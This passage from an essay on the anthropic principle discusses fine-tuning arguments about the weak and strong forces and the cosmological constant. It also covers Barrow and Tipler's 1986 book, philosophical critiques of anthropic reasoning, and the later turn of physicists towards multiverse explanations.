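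When Sandora requires starlight between 400 and 1,100 nanometres, the widest range he considers usable for photosynthesis, the last figure rises only to 5 in 10 million. Excluding convective stars, whose flares may strip planets of their atmospheres, gives 3 in 10 million. The probability reaches 0.32 only when he combines photosynthesis with the assumption that life is proportional to the total entropy a planet produces from starlight over its star's lifetime. In this calculation, neither photosynthesis nor the type of star is enough to explain why gravity is weak, as Carter had hoped a condition on stars would.

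### The weak force

The weak force converts neutrons into protons and vice versa. It also governs how neutrinos, very light particles that barely interact with anything, collide with matter. Carr and Rees argued that the early production of helium and the explosion of supernovae both point to α_G ~ α_w⁴, where α_w is the strength of the weak force.

The meaning of this formula depends on the definition of α_w. Physicists measure the force by the Fermi constant, G_F, which is not a pure number. To make it one, in units where ħ and c equal 1, they have to multiply it by the square of some mass. The proton's mass gives 10⁻⁵, the value Adams uses, and the electron's gives 3 × 10⁻¹². Carr quotes 10⁻¹⁰, which fits well because the fourth root of α_G is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the proton's mass, however, α_w⁴ is too large by a factor of 10¹⁸, and with the electron's mass it is too small by a factor of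 nearly 10⁸.

Working through the production of helium shows which masses belong in the relation. In the first second after the Big Bang, weak reactions converted neutrons and protons into each other at a rate of about G_F²T⁵, with temperature now measured as an energy. The universe was expanding at a rate of about T²/M_P, where M_P is the Planck mass. The reactions effectively stopped when the expansion overtook them, at

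T ~ (G_F²M_P)^(−1/3) ≈ 0.8 MeV.

A neutron is 1.3 MeV heavier than a proton. This is similar to the typical thermal energy in the early universe when the reactions converting neutrons and protons into each other became too slow to maintain equilibrium, so neutrons became scarcer than protons without disappearing. By the time nuclei formed, there was about one neutron for every seven protons. Nearly all the neutrons ended up in helium, which made up about a quarter of the mass of ordinary matter.

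The mass difference is between two and three electron masses, so the coincidence amounts to T ~ m_e. In dimensionless form, this is G_Fm_e² ~ (Gm_e²)^(1/4). The left side is 3.0 × 10⁻¹² and the right side is 6.5 × 10⁻¹², so the helium condition in this form holds to about a factor of two.

If the weak force were much weaker, the reactions that convert neutrons and protons into each other would have stopped earlier, leaving nearly equal numbers of both, and almost everything would have become helium. Carr thinks this might rule out observers, because stars that burn helium may not last long enough for life to evolve. A stronger weak force would have left less helium, which does no obvious harm. *The Weak Scale from BBN* (2014) finds that the force's actual strength is in the range where small changes shift the balance from hydrogen to helium. But D'Amico, Strumia and colleagues (2019), in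 *Direct anthropic bound on the weak scale from supernovæ explosions*, doubt that the loss of hydrogen would be severe enough to exclude life, partly because stars and cosmic rays can free more protons later.

Supernovae enter the 1979 argument twice. Page cites them in support of Carter's condition, while Carr's 2022 slides connect them with the weak force. Carr's own review of the conditions includes both: the star has to be radiative, and its neutrinos have to be able to blow off its outer layers. (His summary table prints the two inequalities for convective and radiative stars the wrong way round.)

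D'Amico and colleagues examined the second requirement. When the iron core of a massive star becomes too heavy, it collapses until nuclear forces halt it at a radius of about 20 kilometres. The core rebounds and sends out a shock wave, which loses energy by breaking up iron nuclei and stalls about 100 kilometres from the centre. Neutrinos carry away almost all the energy of the collapse, and a few per cent of it could restart the shock if they delivered it over the right length of time. In a real core they travel only a few centimetres between collisions and take about a second to escape. They would leave at once if the weak nuclear force were much weaker, and would emerge too slowly to help if it were much stronger.

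This condition contains the same combination of G_F and M_P as the helium condition, but with the proton's mass in place of the electron's. It also has a factor of about a hundred in v, the energy scale that sets the strength of the weak force. Since G_F varies as 1/v², a factor of a hundred in v becomes a factor of 10¹⁶ in α_w⁴. The simple formula α_G ~ α_w⁴ is therefore a poor guide to which stars explode.

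D'Amico and colleagues expect explosions when v lies between about a fifth of its actual value and perhaps 20 per cent above it. The weak force could then be up to 25 times stronger than it is, but only about 30 per cent weaker. To check their reasoning, they simulated a star of 15 solar masses with G_F between a quarter and eight times its real value. The neutrinos behaved as expected, but the star never exploded, even with the real value of G_F. Simulations that treat a star as perfectly spherical are known to fail in this way, so nobody has confirmed the narrow window. Some astrophysicists also think that collapse can set off a thermonuclear explosion without help from neutrinos, which would remove the limit.

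A more radical test removes the weak force altogether. Roni Harnik, Graham Kribs and Gilad Perez proposed this in *A Universe Without Weak Interactions* (2006), and Grohs and colleagues returned to it in 2018. Without the weak force, equal numbers of protons and neutrons would normally fuse into helium. According to Adams's account of this work, having fewer protons and neutrons per photon would avoid this by making early fusion less complete. Our universe has about 6 for every 10 billion photons. With fewer than about 1 per 10 billion, enough hydrogen and deuterium (hydrogen with an added neutron) would survive for stars to burn deuterium for about a billion years.

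So the helium limit applies only if the other constants stay fixed. Oxygen is the harder problem because, according to D'Amico and colleagues, it comes almost entirely from collapsing massive stars in our universe, and the white-dwarf explosions that might replace them destroy most of the lighter elements. Adams's medium-sized stars do make oxygen, but it is still unsettled whether they would release enough to support life.

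### The deuteron and the diproton

Carr and Rees's third condition concerns the two simplest possible nuclei with more than one particle. A proton and a neutron bind to form a deuteron, the nucleus of deuterium. Two protons would form a diproton, but the strong nuclear force is slightly too weak to hold them together. The Sun's main chain of reactions therefore begins only when two protons collide and one of them turns into a neutron at that moment. This change depends on the weak force and is very rare, so the Sun burns slowly.

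Carr gives the limits as changes in the strength of the strong force. An increase of 2 per cent would bind the diproton, and all the protons would pair up soon after the Big Bang, leaving no hydrogen for stars. An increase of 10 per cent would allow nuclei of unlimited size. A decrease of 5 per cent would unbind the deuteron, leaving hydrogen as the only element.

The predicted loss of hydrogen may not happen. The blog post *the anthropic principle takes another hit* (World of Weird Things, 2009) reports an objection by the physicists James MacDonald and Dermott Mullan that a stronger nuclear force would also make it easier for protons to bind to neutrons, which would compete with the formation of diprotons.

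Stars could also be stable if diprotons were bound. Two protons could then fuse without the slow weak interaction, but the star would not explode, because it burns only fast enough to replace the heat it loses. If its fuel reacts more readily, it expands and settles at a lower central temperature. Luke Barnes studied this case in *Binding the diproton in stars* (2015). Adams finds that even if the reactions were 10¹⁶ times faster, the central temperature would drop from 15 million to about 1 million kelvin and the star would otherwise work normally.

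For a universe without stable deuterons, Adams describes four ways in which stars could still shine or make heavier elements:

- Stars below about 0.8 solar masses can shine by slowly contracting under gravity.
- Stars above about 5.6 solar masses can make heavy nuclei when they explode.
- Three particles can fuse at nearly the same time, provided an unstable deuteron lasts at least 10⁻²¹ seconds.
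- Carbon, nitrogen and oxygen can act as catalysts for hydrogen fusion, even if heavy elements make up only one part in 10¹⁴ of the star.

The last route needs some heavy elements to begin with, which the exploding stars could provide.

Adams calculates that if the deuteron must be bound and the diproton unbound, the strong force has to be within about 15 per cent of its actual strength. Without those two requirements, and leaving aside the production of carbon, which raises separate questions, he allows it a range of three powers of ten. However, he counts a universe as viable if it makes complex nuclei, planets, stars and galaxies. His results show that these can form without a bound deuteron or with a bound diproton, but not that life would follow.

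### Page's estimate of the proton's charge and mass

The relation α_G ~ α²⁰ cannot fix either constant by itself, since any value of α has a matching value of α_G. Page therefore added a second relation, this time from particle physics. In theories that unify the forces, their strengths meet at some very high energy, which he takes to be close to the Planck energy. At lower energies the strong force becomes stronger, and the proton's mass marks roughly the point at which it becomes very strong. The change is logarithmic, so a modest number such as 137 can correspond to an enormous ratio of masses. Page obtains

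1/α ≈ (5/π) ln(1/α_G).

The coefficient depends on whole numbers, such as the three families of quarks, and not on any measured strength or mass. With the measured α_G, the formula gives 140 for 1/α. The 1979 paper already contained a cruder version, 1/α ~ ln(1/α_G), but Carr and Rees did not combine it with α_G ~ α²⁰. Page did this as well. The results, as fractions of the measured values, are:

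| Relations combined | Proton's charge | Proton's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Carr and Rees's logarithm, without the factor of 10 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Page's logarithm, without the factor of 10 | 0.92 | 0.001 |
| Page's logarithm, with the factor of 10 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Page's logarithm, with 15 in place of 10 | 0.99 | 1.007 |

Without the factor of 10, Page's estimate of the charge is 8 per cent too low and his estimate of the mass is too low by a factor of nearly a thousand, which he remarks is an error of only 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale. With the factor of 10, the charge is about 2 per cent too low and the mass is too low by a factor of about three. The cruder logarithm from 1979 comes slightly closer to the measured mass without any adjustment, so a close match is not good evidence that an estimate's reasoning is right.

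The factor of 10 also affects whether the results count as predictions. It comes from m_e/m_p ~ 10α², where the measured coefficient is 10.2, and Page writes that Carr and Rees's choice was "no doubt biased by the observed value". Including the factor therefore amounts to using the measured ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's. The factor is raised to the fourth power, so the result is very sensitive to it. Page calls it a cheat to treat the improved figures as predictions. He suggests only that a better calculation could plausibly produce a factor of about 10 or 15.

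Carr goes further and says that Page's argument constrains the electron's charge to 3 per cent. But that figure is the difference between one estimate and the measured charge, not a measure of how far the charge could change before observers became impossible. The estimate also relies on the doubtful premise that planets need convective stars. Its second relation assumes supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner. D'Amico and colleagues note that colliders have found the Higgs boson but not the new particles that most theorists expected to accompany it.

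## Barrow and Tipler, and the dispute over what the argument explains

On the last page of *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world*, Carr and Rees write that the anthropic explanation of nature's coincidences is physically unsatisfactory and may never be "much more than a philosophical curiosity". They object that nobody had yet used the principle to predict anything, that it presupposes a kind of observer that needs heavy elements and certain types of star and planet, and that it yields the constants only to within an order of magnitude. They also allow that a future physical theory might explain some of the coincidences without mentioning observers.

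Rees was just as cautious in his 1980 Milne Lecture, which Kragh quotes. He said that anthropic reasoning offers at best a "stop-gap satisfaction of our curiosity" about things that physics cannot yet explain.

In the same year the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Rozental published a review of what would happen if the constants were different, which covered much of the same ground. According to Kragh, Rozental saw no reason to single out life, because the constants already matter for nuclei, atoms and chemical compounds. He proposed a "principle of effectiveness", which holds that the actual laws and constants are necessary for stable structures of any kind, from nuclei to clusters of galaxies. This principle describes the physics more cleanly but leaves out the selection effect, because observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits observers, while there is no comparable reason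 for a universe to contain nuclei.

### The 1986 book

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Barrow and Tipler expanded the subject of Carr and Rees's eight-page article into a book of about 700 pages. John Barrow was an astronomer at the University of Sussex, and Frank Tipler was a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans. They adapted three of the book's figures from Carr and Rees, including the plot of masses against sizes that opens the chapter on physics and astrophysics. They attributed the plot's empty regions to the instability of most possible structures and to the limits of what we can detect. They then derived the stable sizes as Carr and Rees had, but in more detail.

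The size of a white dwarf is not an anthropic result, though a reader could easily take it for one because the chapter is titled "The Weak Anthropic Principle in Physics and Astrophysics".

Other chapters go well beyond the 1979 paper. They cover the history of design arguments since antiquity, the number of dimensions of space, the chemistry of water and carbon, quantum mechanics, extraterrestrial intelligence and the far future. Barrow and Tipler think there is probably no extraterrestrial intelligence in our galaxy with which we could communicate.

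Barrow and Tipler also changed the definitions. Carter's weak principle was about our place and time, and his strong principle was about the constants. Barrow and Tipler's weak principle covers the observed values of "all physical and cosmological quantities", including the constants, and refers specifically to carbon-based life. Lewis and Barnes (2021) point out in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* that this merges Carter's two principles into one.

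Barrow and Tipler's strong anthropic principle is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. Carter's version sounds similar, but he used "must" only to express an inference from the fact that observers exist. Barrow and Tipler suggest three interpretations of their principle: that someone designed the universe to produce observers, that observers are necessary to bring the universe into being, or that our universe could not exist without an ensemble of others. The second is John Wheeler's "participatory anthropic principle", which he drew from the role of measurement in quantum mechanics. Barrow and Tipler call the strong principle speculative and warn readers not to infer from the book what the two of them believe.

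Barrow and Tipler then add a final anthropic principle, according to which intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it does, "will never die out". They propose it because, if life had to come into existence, they find it hard to see why it should disappear before it has had any large-scale effect. They calculate what would allow information-processing to continue for ever, and conclude that the universe must eventually collapse in a very special way. They also derive some consequences for particle physics. These are real predictions, but the main one now looks wrong. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and unless the cause of the acceleration changes, the universe will not collapse.

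Earman (1987) observed in *The Sap Also Rises* that even evidence that life will last for ever would not have proved the principle, because it would not show that life has to last for ever.

### Two meanings of "strong"

The new definitions led critics and defenders to argue about different principles under the same name. For example, they disagreed about whether the strong principle implies a designer, as it does on one of Barrow and Tipler's readings. William Press, reviewing the book in 1986, saw the anthropic principle as a "resurgence of teleological belief in science" (belief that nature has purposes) and thought it threatened modern science. The philosopher John Leslie takes design seriously as an explanation of fine-tuning, but he insists that it has nothing to do with the anthropic principle as he and Carter understand it. Press's complaint is fair against the design reading of Barrow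 and Tipler's principle, but it doesn't apply to Carter's.

Some of the confusion was older than the book. Earman notes that in 1981 the philosopher George Gale attributed to Carter the view that a universe can be real only if it could contain observers. Carter explicitly rejected this reading in 1983.

Other reviewers admired the book's scholarship more than its conclusions. Kragh, who reviewed it in 1987, was impressed but accused Barrow and Tipler of using the authority of science to mystify its spiritual consequences, which he called "escapistic physics". The science writer Martin Gardner, in The New York Review of Books, found the book fascinating and exasperating. He praised its history of design arguments but renamed the final principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

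### Is it a tautology?

Gardner also misreports Barrow and Tipler as admitting that the weak principle is a trivial tautology, which they deny. They call the principle uncontroversial but say it could have counted against a serious theory, the steady-state theory, which does not explain why the expansion time matches the lifetimes of stars.

Earman finds hardly more than a tautology in the principle's wording, but he thinks Dicke's use of it was sound. He explains it with probabilities. Let C be Dirac's coincidence. Its probability is about 1 given Dirac's theory, but standard cosmology seems to make it very unlikely, since there the two numbers agree only for a while. On this comparison C is strong evidence for Dirac. But we also know L, that life like ours exists now, and Dicke showed that

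Pr(C | L and standard cosmology) ≈ 1.

Dirac's advantage then disappears. Earman compares this to fishing with a net that cannot hold fish shorter than six inches. If we catch only longer fish, we learn little about what is in the sea. On his account, the principle is just the rule that one should use all the evidence, and the hard part is the astrophysics that makes the probability close to 1.

It also matters how probable each theory makes L. Earman thinks anthropic arguments tend to neglect this, and that it weakens Barrow and Tipler's example. A steady-state universe should contain many places suitable for life, which is not true of a typical Big Bang universe. This could make up for the steady-state theory's failure to explain the match between the two times.

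The constants raise a harder problem. Earman imagines a creator who throws a dart at a board on which every point represents a possible universe. If only a tiny area of the board represents habitable universes and the dart lands there, the fact that nobody would have noticed a miss doesn't explain the hit. He also tells the story of Harry, who wakes up without a broken bone after his car plunges over a cliff. Harry has every right to be surprised that he is in one piece, even though he should not be surprised that he observes himself in one piece, since otherwise he would not be observing anything.

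If a great many cars go over cliffs, however, a few drivers will probably survive, and the number of cars helps explain each survival. A real ensemble of universes would explain the constants in the same way, as Carter had argued. Carr says that the strong principle becomes the weak one in a multiverse. Earman, Carter and Carr therefore largely agree about the logic, and the main question is whether there is any reason to believe the ensemble exists.

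In 1987 Earman found only one proposal for multiple universes promising. He objected that if the universe repeatedly collapsed and expanded again, nobody could say what would connect one cycle with the next, and that Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Carter had invoked, was itself in dispute. He took Andrei Linde's version of inflation more seriously. Inflation is the theory that the early universe went through a burst of extremely rapid expansion. In Linde's version, this creates many regions, each larger than the universe we can observe, with different kinds of particles and even different numbers of dimensions. Earman still thought this proposal too speculative to rely on.

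Leslie argues that the fine-tuning is itself evidence for either many universes or design. Earman replies that we cannot reject an assumption just because it leaves us puzzled. He is right that puzzlement alone proves nothing, but if a theory with independent support implied many universes with different constants, the fact that ours permits life would count in the theory's favour, or at least not against it.

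### Did it ever predict anything?

Carr now cites Fred Hoyle's carbon resonance and Steven Weinberg's limit on the cosmological constant in reply to the charge that anthropic arguments come after the fact.

Stars make carbon from three helium nuclei. Two of them first combine into beryllium-8, which falls apart after about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, so the third has to arrive almost immediately. In a star hot enough to burn helium, there is only about one beryllium-8 nucleus for every ten billion helium nuclei. Early in 1953 Hoyle found that the process would leave too little carbon, because the carbon kept turning into oxygen. He worked out that the carbon nucleus needed an excited state at about 7.68 MeV, slightly above the combined energy of beryllium-8 and helium. This resonance would speed up carbon production by a factor of about ten million. Oxygen has a state at 7.10 MeV. If it were slightly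 higher, at 7.16 MeV, it would speed up the destruction of carbon in the same way. Experimenters at the California Institute of Technology soon confirmed that the carbon state exists.

Kragh, in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, shows that neither Hoyle nor his contemporaries connected this state with life. The earliest anthropic discussion of it that Kragh knows of is in Carr and Rees's paper, though they maintained there that the principle had predicted nothing. Ten years later, in a book with the science writer John Gribbin, Rees called it the only genuine anthropic prediction. Gribbin and Rees attributed the argument from our existence to Hoyle in a quotation that Kragh describes as invented.

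Life adds nothing to the argument that stars must be able to make carbon. One can still reconstruct the prediction as starting from the carbon in our bodies, but the argument works equally well from the carbon in stars and gas.

How much the resonance matters is also disputed. Carr says that making carbon requires the strong force to be within 0.1 per cent of its actual strength. But beryllium-8 is unstable by only about 0.1 MeV, and Fred Adams points out in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* that if nuclei were bound slightly more tightly, it would be stable and stars could make carbon in two ordinary steps without any resonance.

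Weinberg's limit is a much better example, because he published it in 1987, eleven years before astronomers had good evidence for a cosmological constant. The constant is the energy of empty space, and simple estimates from quantum theory exceed its actual value by about 120 powers of ten. Most physicists expected some unknown principle to make it exactly zero. Weinberg asked how large it could be in a universe with observers. Matter thins out as the universe expands, while the energy of empty space keeps the same density. Once that energy dominates, the expansion accelerates, and any gas that has not yet gathered into galaxies can no longer do so. The energy of empty space therefore cannot be much denser than matter was when galaxies formed.

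Weinberg knew that some objects had formed by the time the universe was about a fifth of its present size, when matter was more than a hundred times denser than today. Allowing for the extra density of a collapsing cloud, he got a limit of several hundred times the present density of matter. The measured value is a little over twice the density of matter, so his limit was roughly two powers of ten too generous. (Carr's 2022 slides give the limit as 0.6 of the critical density, which must be a slip, because the measured value is 0.7.)

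An upper limit on the cosmological constant does not predict its value. In 1998 Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg therefore assumed that all values in the relevant range are equally common, and calculated that between 5 and 12 per cent of observers would measure a constant as small as ours. Under that assumption our value is not very unusual, which is a far better result than an estimate that is wrong by 120 powers of ten.

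Barrow and Tipler discuss another prediction, developed from an idea of Carter's. Intelligent life took 4.6 billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the time the Sun can support it. Carter thought it unlikely that evolution and the Sun would have similar timescales by chance. He inferred that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that it tends to appear late on the few planets where it appears at all. The more improbable steps its evolution requires, the less habitable time should remain afterward. In his foreword to the book, Wheeler gives the result for seven steps, which is that the Earth should remain habitable for less than an eighth of the time already past, or under 600 million years. But nobody knows how many improbable steps there were. The argument also concerns our place in time, as Dicke's did, so we can learn nothing about the constants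 from it.

### Life like ours, and rough numbers

Carr and Rees worried in 1979 that they had assumed too much about what observers need. Carr now replies that the tunings concern complexity more than life. Lewis and Barnes make the same point with extreme cases, arguing that a universe will not contain life of any kind if it collapses after one second or if no two particles in it ever stick together.

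That is convincing for universes like these, but most of the conditions in the 1979 paper are much less extreme. Universes without convective stars or bound deuterons could still form complex structures, so an appeal to complexity in general does not justify those conditions.

The complaint that the argument gives only orders of magnitude also applies to the derivations of sizes. Barrow and Tipler admit that it is "an article of faith" that the numerical factors they drop are close to one. For the constants, Carr answers that a multiverse can accommodate their exact values, because our universe only has to be one in which observers can live, not the best possible one for life. This is reasonable, but a multiverse that accommodates any habitable value predicts very little. It becomes testable only when someone specifies how common each value is, and it can then fail, as Sandora's simplest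 calculation did for the strength of gravity.

### Could a deeper theory replace it?

Heinz Pagels, a particle physicist, called the anthropic principle "the lazy man's approach to science" in 1985. He asked why anyone would spend years looking for a fundamental explanation if an easy one was available. His best example was that the universe looks nearly the same in every direction. In 1973 Barry Collins and Stephen Hawking had explained this with an ensemble of universes in which only the most uniform ones form galaxies, and summed up their answer as "because we are here". Inflation later provided a mechanism that smooths the universe whether or not observers exist. Gardner notes that Barrow and Tipler criticise Collins and Hawking too.

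Inflation also offers a physical explanation for why the density of the universe matches its rate of expansion, which Carter had needed his strong principle to explain. According to Earman, changing the density at the earliest times by about one part in 10⁵⁵ would have made the universe either collapse long ago or become almost empty. Inflation drives a wide range of starting densities towards the required value. Ordinary physics has therefore weakened anthropic explanations in at least two cases, although neither involves the constants that Carr and Rees discussed.

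Carr and Rees wrote in 1979 that even if a theory explained every coincidence, it would still be remarkable that the relationships it required were also the ones that suit life. Lewis and Barnes quote this with approval and ask why such a theory should be one that allows life. The astronomer Charley Lineweaver put the opposite view to them, saying "There is no fine-tuning if there are no knobs", where the knobs are constants that could have had other values.

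The surprise Carr and Rees describe is understandable, but it does not support an anthropic explanation. If a theory allowed only one set of constants, there would be no universes with other constants that lacked observers, and so no selection effect. The match between the theory and the needs of life would have to remain a coincidence, as Carr accepts.

### Where Carr and Rees stand now

In 1982 Carr found explanations based on many universes "rather bizarre". He said that if the universe was tailor-made for life, he would leave it to the theologians to identify the tailor. Physicists have since found more reasons to take many universes seriously. In many versions of inflation, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, may allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ states of empty space, each with its own constants.

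Opinion shifted accordingly. Alan Guth, the main inventor of inflation, said in 1988 that people turn to the anthropic principle when they "can't think of anything better to do"; he later became an advocate of the multiverse. Physicists met at Rees's home in Cambridge in 2001 to discuss anthropic arguments. Physics World reported that a growing number of eminent physicists were interested, and described Rees as one of the principle's foremost advocates. The physics Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek recalled that the meeting had "a defensive air". He wrote that by the time of a 2005 meeting, the leading theorists had joined "the prophets in the wilderness".

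In his 2022 lecture, Carr discusses several explanations, including a creator, Wheeler's idea about consciousness, a possible final theory, and selection in a multiverse, which some physicists like. He concedes that much of this lies outside established cosmology, in what he calls "metacosmology", but argues that the boundary moves as evidence comes in. The Big Bang theory also once sounded far-fetched. He suggests that once complexity begins to grow, it may inevitably lead to mind, which is a stronger claim than any selection effect requires.

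Rees once said that he was confident enough in the multiverse to bet his dog's life on it. In *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse* (2020), however, he and the astrophysicist Mario Livio call the multiverse speculative, though they consider its existence a scientific question. They argue that if it exists, some features of our world may have only an anthropic explanation. In 1980 Rees expected such explanations to serve only until physics found better ones, but he now accepts that some of the constants may have no better explanation.
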